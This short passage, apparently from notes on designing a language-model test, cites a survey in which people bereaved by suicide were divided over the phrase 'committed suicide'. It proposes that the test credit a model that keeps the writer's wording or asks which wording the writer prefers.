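In Padmanathan and colleagues' survey, people affected by the suicide of someone they knew were sharply divided over "committed suicide", and no description of the reader would have predicted every answer. For wording this divisive, the test could give credit to a model that keeps the writer's phrase or asks which phrase the writer prefers.
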